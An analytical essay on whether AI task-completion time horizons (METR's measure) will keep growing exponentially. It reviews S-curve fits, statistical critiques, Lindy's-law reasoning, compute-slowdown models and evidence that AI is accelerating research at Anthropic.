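Ge and colleagues argued in February 2026 that the growth in horizons might already be slowing. They fitted a single logistic curve to the horizons of the 15 models that METR had counted as state of the art, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The curve's midpoint fell on 6 June 2025, when leading models had horizons of around two hours. A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its value at the midpoint, so the fitted ceiling must have been between three and five hours.

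Their second model has two drivers:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

"Base" is what a model can do without step-by-step reasoning, and the reasoning term applies only to models trained to reason that way. Each follows its own S-curve over time, and γ₁ and γ₂ set the sizes of their contributions. The fitted midpoints were 21 November 2024 for base capability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. This is a small version of the succession account, in which reasoning took over as base models levelled off. It is also the simplest case of the theorem about multiplied S-curves, in which growth ends in a plateau if nobody adds another driver.

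The second midpoint was still more than six months away when the data ended. Ge and colleagues therefore had to estimate it from about half a dozen reasoning models on the lower half of the curve, where the ceiling is hardest to identify.

They scored each curve by its mean squared error, the average squared gap between fitted and measured horizons. The square root of that error gives the typical size of a miss in minutes.

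| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical miss (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 | 5 |
| Two drivers, both S-curves | 204 | 14 |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 |
| Two drivers, flexible curves | 512 | 23 |
| Two drivers, both exponential | 2,875 | 54 |

### Why the scores say little about the shape

The scores that clearly favor the single S-curve measure errors in minutes, so they depend almost entirely on the latest models. GPT-5's horizon was 137 minutes, and a curve that misses it by 10% adds 188 to the sum of squared errors. The first GPT-4's horizon was about 3.5 minutes, and a curve that put it at a tenth of that would add only 10. METR fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons, so a tenfold error counts the same for any model and far more than a 10% error.

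METR's line was therefore bound to do badly on a test in minutes. An exponential fitted to minutes would have scored better, but the comparison doesn't include one. The last row of the table shows how much the fitting method matters. The model with two exponential drivers becomes METR's exponential if the reasoning term is set close to zero, so it should be able to do at least as well. It scored eight times worse because Ge and colleagues fitted it to successes and failures on individual tasks but scored it on horizons.

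Logarithms also suit the measurement better, since the uncertainty in a horizon is roughly proportional to its size. If GPT-5's true horizon could be anywhere from about 70 to 270 minutes, a curve that typically passes within five minutes of the measured values is probably following some of the noise. (METR notes that comparisons between models are a little more precise than this, because their errors are correlated.)

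Ge and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems. They say that the scores are not a fair comparison, that their models have more parameters than METR's, and that they tested every curve on the data used to fit it. They call continued exponential growth plausible and say they want to show how fragile forecasts of it are. The version for ICML, a machine-learning conference, has the same aim but a firmer title, *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

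### How the forecast fared

Claude Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15 models, was above the single S-curve before the paper came out. METR had added it to the chart in December 2025 with a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. By itself, this was weak evidence against the curve, because the model's 95% confidence interval extended down to 1 hour and 49 minutes.

Claude Opus 4.6, released the same month as the paper, was harder to reconcile with the single curve, because even the bottom of its interval, 5.3 hours, was above that curve's likely ceiling. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* ranks the paper first in a "hall of fame" of S-curves that people saw too early, because the next model released was far above the paper's projection.

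The two-driver model held up longer because its forecast stayed close to METR's original line until about July 2026. If that line passed through GPT-5's horizon, it would reach a horizon of about 7 hours by then. Reasoning would be at its midpoint and base capability nearly level, so the horizon could at most roughly double from there, to about 14 hours. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with its warning about measurements above 16 hours. In November Kinniment and colleagues used harder tasks and still found a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The predicted plateau had not appeared five months after the second midpoint.

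Ge and colleagues also made a narrower claim, which has held up better. They wrote that METR's line amounts to a prediction that new breakthroughs will keep arriving, and that exponential growth will end if they stop. They added that the data can't settle whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning is coming, and that this is a question for people who know the field. None of the later models contradicts this. But the claim is hard to test unless someone defines a breakthrough beforehand. Otherwise, people can credit any continued growth to a new one, such as AI's own contribution to AI research.

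### Four shapes that fit equally well

Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, compared four possible paths for the ability of AI systems over time: a straight line, a quadratic that accelerates, a power law that can speed up or slow down, and an S-curve with a ceiling. Ability is on a scale where a straight line means exponential growth in horizons. Moss scored the paths on how well they predicted results left out of the fit. The scores were within about six points of one another, too close to show which path was best.

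| Path of ability | Average date for a one-month horizon | Average date for a 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| S-curve | Almost never | Almost never |

The three paths without a ceiling reach a month-long task horizon less than a year apart. They reach a horizon of 125 years, a threshold used in forecasts of when AI could automate coding, two and a half years apart. With the S-curve, horizons almost never reach either level.

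A METR researcher commented that Moss had left out the oldest models and that some of the curves would fit them badly. Moss then added data going back to 2019, and the scores came out even closer, within about three points of each other. Moss also tried a curve that rises to infinity at a certain date. The estimated date hardly moved from the starting assumption, because the data contained almost no information about it.

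The straight-line version gave a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% interval from 3.7 to 5.1 months. That interval assumes the straight line is correct, so it leaves out uncertainty about the trend's shape, which matters most for long forecasts.

### Better statistics for the same plot

Better estimates of each model's horizon might make a bend easier to see. Fithian and co-author Drew Nguyen tried to produce them in October 2026. Their starting point was a version of METR's formula in which the log-odds of success fall in a straight line as the logarithm of human time rises. Their first model lets that line curve:

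log-odds of success = α − β × f(log₂ t)

Here α is an AI system's ability, t is the time a task takes people, and f converts that time into difficulty for AI. The function f must never decrease and is the same for every system. METR had already tried curves without success, probably because it fitted a separate curve to each system.

The second model gives each task its own difficulty, which can differ from what we would expect from its length, and allows related tasks to be hard or easy together. It also allows for the tendency of repeated attempts at a task to end the same way. If the attempts were independent, a system would get the same result every time on about 60% of tasks. The actual figure was 83%, so repeated attempts add much less information than the same number of independent attempts would.

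Fithian and Nguyen tested both models on groups of related tasks left out of the fit, and both models beat the starting formula on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from GPT-4-era systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Those horizons fall within the flat stretch of f between 2 and 30 minutes, and some of the new horizon estimates for these systems are outside METR's original 95% intervals.

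The overall slope remained. None of the models uses release dates, and Fithian and Nguyen say they do not challenge the exponential growth. They also plotted ability directly, without converting it into human time, and after rescaling the result was almost identical to METR's plot (R² = 0.996). The rise therefore doesn't depend on the exact conversion from ability to hours, at least over the range tested.

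Estimates of how long people take to complete the tasks are a separate source of error. ErnestScribbler found that allowing for uncertainty in these times widens the intervals for individual horizons by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift all the horizons by a factor of 2.3 but would not change the doubling time.

METR's tasks stop at about 30 hours, and Fithian and Nguyen see no reason why f, which relates task length to difficulty, should stay nearly straight beyond that. If difficulty rose steeply between a day and a week, growth in horizons would appear to slow even if ability kept improving at the same rate. Another stretch where difficulty barely rises with length would make growth appear to speed up.

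### How soon would a bend show up?

Even a real bend takes time to detect. If the doubling time suddenly lengthened from 3.6 months to 7.2, horizons would take 7.2 months to fall a factor of two below the old trend line, and a factor of two is the size of METR's error bar for one model. If growth stopped completely, it would take 3.6 months. Several models together could reveal a slowdown earlier, though companies release new models irregularly and METR doesn't measure all of them.

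It can remain unclear for a long time whether a trend has bent, as with the upward bend of 2024. METR's first paper noted a possible speed-up, but only six models supported it. Epoch AI later found an acceleration on three measures of AI progress, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found none on WeirdML, but it had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which was too little for a good test.

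### A rule for trends nobody understands

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander suggests that people who don't trust any model of what drives AI should assume by default that a trend will probably last about as long again as it already has. This rule is often called Lindy's law.

The rule follows from assuming that we are looking at the trend at a random moment in its life. If it has lasted t years, it will end within x more years only if we are already in the last x/(t + x) of its total life. The chance of that is

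x / (t + x)

The chance is one half when x equals t, so the median remaining life is t. (The average is infinite, because the rule leaves a small chance of extremely long lives.) Alexander dates the trend from 2019, so it has lasted seven years so far. The chance that it ends within two more years is then 2/9, or 22%.

The answer depends heavily on the starting date. Alexander counts from the last time the trend changed shape. METR's line steepened in 2024, which *METR Time Horizons* describes as a change from about 3.3-fold growth a year to tenfold. Mowshowitz reports a METR estimate of a speed-up at Anthropic that would put the last change in about October 2025.

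| Start of the count | Years so far | Chance of a change within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Start of rapid scaling, 2019 | 7 | 22% |
| Change of slope, 2024 | 3 | 40% |
| Possible speed-up at Anthropic, October 2025 | 1.2 | 63% |

If the rule counts from the date of the last accepted change, it gives a chance of about 40%, nearly twice Alexander's figure. The rule doesn't distinguish slowdowns from speed-ups, and the 2024 change was a speed-up, so 40% is not the chance that progress will slow.

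The assumption that we are observing the trend at a random moment is also doubtful. People notice a trend when it is doing well, as they did with Kryder's law shortly before it failed. If AI attracted attention in the same way, the rule would overestimate how long the present pace will last.

### The line or the drivers?

Alexander's other examples are forecasts that predicted a bend too early. The United Nations repeatedly expected falling birth rates to level off in countries where they kept falling. The yearly World Energy Outlook kept predicting that solar installations would stop growing. Alexander picked these failures to illustrate one kind of mistake, but forecasters who extended the old trend in hard-disk density made the opposite one.

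There is also a more general reason to trust the trend line over stories about its drivers. Sceptics are often right that a particular driver is running out, but something they had not considered replaces it. Known obstacles are easy to describe, but the ways around them may not exist yet, so an honest list of drivers will tend to look too short. The visible drivers may also result from something more lasting, such as the money available to whoever finds the next improvement. On this view, a simple extrapolation deserves some weight even when nobody can say what will sustain the trend.

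*METR Time Horizons* may be an example of the problem. It predicted that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute spending. The reasoning is sound, but the doubling time METR reported in November 2026 still corresponds to tenfold growth a year. The prediction could yet prove correct, since it also covers 2027.

One reply is that extrapolation's record depends on which trends we count. World population growth, for example, has been slowing for about 60 years. Farmer and Lafond's cost data support extrapolation, while the five-year forecasts by Sood and colleagues mostly do not.

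A stronger reply is that almost every exponential becomes an S-curve, but knowing this doesn't help much in predicting when. Physical limits are surprisingly close on a log plot. A thousand people whose numbers grew by 0.9% a year would be as numerous as the atoms in the observable universe after about 20,000 years. It is therefore safe to predict that a trend will bend at some point. But a curve with a ceiling has an extra parameter, so it can fit past data better than an exponential while giving a very unstable estimate of the ceiling. On this view, a slight lean towards earlier bends is reasonable in general, but knowledge of the particular process deserves more trust where there is any.

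The faster a trend grows, the less uncertainty about its ceiling affects the predicted date of the bend. If one estimate of the ceiling is a hundred times higher than another, the trend needs 6.6 doublings to get from the lower to the higher. That takes two years at the pace METR reported in November 2026 and more than thirteen at the pace of Moore's law.

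## What happens to AI doubling times when an input slows or a new one appears?

A model of the inputs can show how far the trend would bend if one of them slowed down, but past horizons can't show when it will bend. Compute is the easiest input to forecast, because AI companies plan their spending years ahead. AI's work on AI research is harder to forecast and could speed the trend up instead.

### A model in which everything depends on compute

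Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start by assuming that a model's time horizon Y depends only on its effective compute, which is its training compute C multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms A:

Y = F(A × C)

F can be any smooth function. Since growth rates add when quantities multiply,

growth rate of Y = ε × (growth rate of C + growth rate of A)

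where ε (epsilon) is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%.

For algorithms, they use Jones's equation for research, but with the compute E that companies spend on experiments in place of the number of researchers. After a while this gives

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

As before, λ allows for duplicated work and β for ideas getting harder to find. If companies always split their compute between training and experiments in the same proportions, C and E grow at the same rate, and the two results combine into

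growth rate of Y = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

Halving the growth rate of compute would then halve the growth rate of horizons and double their doubling time, provided ε stays constant. Whitfill and colleagues infer that it has been constant because horizons and OpenAI's research compute both grew at steady rates until 2025. But two steady trends can't show that one causes the other. The number of AI researchers was also growing exponentially, and the model leaves it out.

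A better test of ε is to compare models that share the same algorithms but differ in compute. Whitfill and colleagues did this with Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 model families. They estimated most of the time horizons from benchmark scores. They measured the Llama models' horizons directly, but less carefully than METR usually does. A single slope fitted the 30 data points fairly well, with an R² of 0.91 over a roughly ten-thousandfold range of compute.

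The largest models fell somewhat below the line, possibly because Meta trained all sizes of Llama on the same text, which left the larger ones with too little data for their size. Adjusting for this raised R² to 0.95, though some flattening remained. The estimate of ε was 0.45, which means doubling training compute raises the horizon by 37%. At its recent growth rate of 4.4-fold a year, compute alone would double horizons about once a year.

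### How long would a slowdown delay AI?

OpenAI projects, according to press reports, that its compute will grow at about the past rate until around 2028 and more slowly after that. On this path, the model predicts that AI will reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 on the old trend line. At 80% reliability, it predicts that AI will reach the one-month horizon seven years later than the trend implies.

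A slowdown delays higher milestones more because more of the doublings needed to reach them happen after it. If the doubling time lengthens from 7 months to 14, a milestone two doublings away arrives 14 months late, and one six doublings away arrives 42 months late. If a model's 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon, the same milestone is 2.3 doublings further away at 80%, so the slowdown delays it more.

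The forecast is sensitive to the flattening seen in the largest models. When Whitfill and colleagues let ε fall as compute grows, the delay for a one-week horizon at 50% rose from two years to seven. They also assume that compute per dollar keeps improving at its 2018–2025 rate. If part of that improvement came from one-time changes in chip design, compute growth would slow even more.

Their biggest assumption is that a shortage of labour never limits progress. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress* provides some support for this. It reports AI researchers' views on how much abundant AI labour would speed up their field. Most named the time it takes to run experiments as the main constraint, and one said experiments were already queuing for compute.

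Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference. Whitfill and colleagues put OpenAI's staff growth at 1.6-fold a year. With estimates for OpenAI, halving the growth of compute cuts the growth of horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. But AI systems that do research could add labour much faster than a company can hire.

Becker, who co-wrote the forecast, later came to doubt that the delay would matter much. In *Straight lines on graphs*, Becker writes that some algorithmic progress may not depend on compute and that AI labour could outweigh a slowdown. Becker also expects AI to pass remarkable milestones before a slowdown has much effect.

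This last point looks right for one-month tasks, at least on METR's measure. A month is about 167 working hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours in February 2026. If horizons doubled every 3.6 months from there, they would reach a month by spring 2027. Even starting from 5.3 hours, the bottom of that model's confidence interval, they would reach a month in August 2027, before the projected slowdown.

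### If compute growth halved today

How much a slowdown would lengthen today's doubling time depends on where the growth comes from. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, draws on Whitfill and colleagues for an estimate that algorithms account for 46% of the growth in horizons, which leaves 54% for compute. If compute growth halves and algorithms keep improving as before, horizons grow at

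0.46 + 0.54/2 = 0.73

times their old rate. The doubling time lengthens from 3.6 months to 3.6/0.73, or 4.9 months. If algorithms depend entirely on compute, all growth halves and the doubling time becomes 7.2 months.

| Growth of compute | Doubling time if algorithms are unaffected (months) | Doubling time if algorithms depend on compute (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Halves | 4.9 | 7.2 |
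| Stops | 7.8 | Keeps getting longer |

Both answers for halved growth can be right at different times, because algorithmic progress takes time to respond to a slowdown in compute. Suppose λ = 1 and compute was growing 4.4-fold a year before the slowdown. The doubling time would be 4.9 months just after the slowdown, 6.3 months after one year and 6.8 months after two. A forecaster who checked the trend soon after compute slowed would see only part of the effect.

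The 46% is an estimate from other data, combining the slope for Llama and Qwen with a period when horizons doubled about every seven months. Tadepalli gives a range of 31 to 71%. Across that range, the first answer varies from 5.5 to 4.2 months.

The top of the range may fit the current pace better. If extra training compute still adds only about one doubling a year, it accounts for less than 30% of the 3.3 doublings a year that a 3.6-month doubling time implies. The rest would have to come from sources such as better algorithms, reinforcement learning and longer answers. Longer answers also need compute, so a chip shortage would slow some of this growth too.

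### Progress inside Anthropic

AI systems that help build their successors are a possible new driver. To assess Anthropic, METR sent the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to the company for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, compute and staffing.

The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 until then (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). A steady rise in this index corresponds to exponential growth in time horizons, so the same speedup in METR's trend would roughly halve the doubling time.

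The estimate depends a lot on how METR analyses the scores. Other reasonable choices give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. METR's public horizon data do not show a similar speed-up, since the 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues reported is no shorter than METR's January estimate for the period since 2024.

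METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks.

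### A jump or a steeper slope?

A single unusually good model can look like faster growth. Suppose progress used to run at one unit a year. A steady pace of 1.9 units a year and a one-time jump of 0.5 followed by a pace of 1.4 both give 1.9 units after the first year. The difference shows only in the second year, which adds another 1.9 units in the first case and 1.4 in the second.

The candidate for such a jump is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Mowshowitz grants that a jump at Mythos with no other change of pace could fit the public models alone, but argues that the unreleased models in METR's data rule this out. dprkay (2026) replotted the scores in *dprkay's Shortform* on LessWrong and found that a jump plus a slope 1.6 to 1.7 times as steep also fits well. By this reading, progress sped up, but by less than METR's headline figure for much of the year.

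dprkay also points out that researchers need time to learn to use a better model and then to train the next one. If Mythos itself was what sped up research, its effect should appear in the scores only some months later. The error bars are wide enough that all of these patterns could still be noise.

### How much faster are the researchers?

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) infers from the published findings that if AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more.

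Progress comes from both researchers' improvements to algorithms and training compute. Training compute has not sped up, so algorithms have to supply all of the extra growth. If algorithms used to provide half of overall progress, they must now improve three times as fast for that progress to double in speed, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. If they provided two-thirds, two and a half times as fast is enough. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's part in it.

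Labour is also only one of the inputs to better algorithms, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that

speed of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × compute for experiments)

With the same compute, tripling the speed takes nine times as much labour, and doubling it takes four times as much.

A one-time boost to labour would not sustain the new pace, because faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. In Jones's equation, with λ = 1, compute growing 4.4-fold a year and staff growing 1.6-fold, a one-time boost that triples the speed of algorithmic progress leaves that speed only about a third above its old level after a year. AI's contribution has to keep growing to sustain the higher speed. Cotra therefore puts the speed-up in labour today at perhaps tenfold, as if each researcher did ten days of work every day.

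The result depends heavily on the assumption that labour and compute matter equally. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate for OpenAI in which labour has a weight of about two-thirds. With that weight, the initial speed-up in labour would be about three- to fivefold instead of four- to ninefold.

Anthropic's staff informally report about a 12-fold speed-up, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to the calculation. Such reports are hard to check, and Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubted an earlier one, calling it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were making staff even four times as fast across all their work.

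Kwa (2026) tried to infer the speed-up from code output. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa concludes that if the code was as good and as concise as before, coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagree. Kwa's estimate is a lower bound and covers only coding agents, so it is compatible with Cotra's figure but isn't strong evidence for it.

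### Could the speed-up sustain itself?

Tadepalli asks whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in compute or human staff. In this model, AI has to improve in both capability, the share of research tasks it can do, and efficiency, the research it produces per unit of compute on those tasks.

If only efficiency improves, AI completes its own tasks ever faster, but the tasks people still do limit the overall speed, much as in Amdahl's law. If only capability improves, AI can do more tasks, but the same chips have to run them all, so the total amount of AI labour doesn't grow.

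Tadepalli measures each of the two kinds of improvement by its return, meaning the number of doublings that come from each doubling of cumulative research. In the long run, progress accelerates if the lower return is above one, slows if it is below one, and growth is constant only if it is exactly one. In this model, a straight trend line would be a coincidence once AI research had to run on fixed compute and staff.

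Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows at a rate of 0.92 a year and research labour at 0.86. The return to efficiency is the first rate divided by the second, which is 1.07, barely above one. The return to capability is 3.45. This figure is based on METR's time horizons and an assumption about how research work is spread between short and long tasks. Under that assumption, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people.

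Both estimates are very uncertain. In 200,000 simulations that varied the inputs, both returns were above one in 49%, and the return to efficiency was the lower of the two in 80%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability. Published estimates of the growth in efficiency alone run from 0.09 to 1.17 a year, which would put its return between 0.1 and 1.4.

Tadepalli's model leaves out the compute used for experiments, which is the only input to algorithmic progress in Whitfill and colleagues' model. The two papers forecast such different futures largely because they make opposite assumptions about what limits research. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This favours Tadepalli's approach over the short term, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind METR's finding.

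### Why the slope can go either way

In the succession account, a new driver doesn't have to add exactly what the old one lost. Using the 46% estimate, halving the growth of compute would slow the trend from 3.3 doublings a year to 2.4, if algorithmic progress is unaffected. The trend after that depends on how much the new driver adds.

| Doublings a year from the new driver | Total doublings a year | Doubling time (months) |
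|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4 | 4.9 |
| 0.4 | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| 0.9 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| 2.0 | 4.4 | 2.7 |

Only the third row keeps the line straight. Unlike chip makers, AI developers have no shared schedule to help balance gains and losses. They also have good reason to use a new driver immediately, as they did with reasoning in 2024, even if the old ones are still growing.

AI research done by AI could also level off as an input. dprkay points to OpenAI's figures for the researcher at the 90th percentile of AI use, whose daily usage doubled to $7,500 between 10 July and 15 August 2026. Another year at that rate would bring it above $7 million a day. Even if the true cost is a tenth of the stated price, spending per researcher can't keep growing this fast for long. Once that growth slows, further gains would have to come from better or cheaper models.

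A slowdown in compute growth would be the clearest test of whether AI labour can replace compute. If the doubling time of AI time horizons lengthened in proportion to the slowdown within about two years, Whitfill and colleagues' model would look right. If horizons kept doubling at the same rate, another driver must have made up the difference.

Tracking how much compute a model needs to reach a fixed score would also help, because this separates better algorithms from larger budgets. Tadepalli estimates that knowing the growth rate of efficiency would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether progress can accelerate by itself.

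Anthropic's scores over the next year could be informative even if compute keeps growing. If the pace falls back from 1.9 times the old rate, that would suggest a one-time boost. If it stays near 1.9 times, AI's contribution is probably growing just fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and the log plot would show a new, steeper straight line. If the pace keeps rising, the doubling time will shorten with each generation of models and the line will curve upwards.
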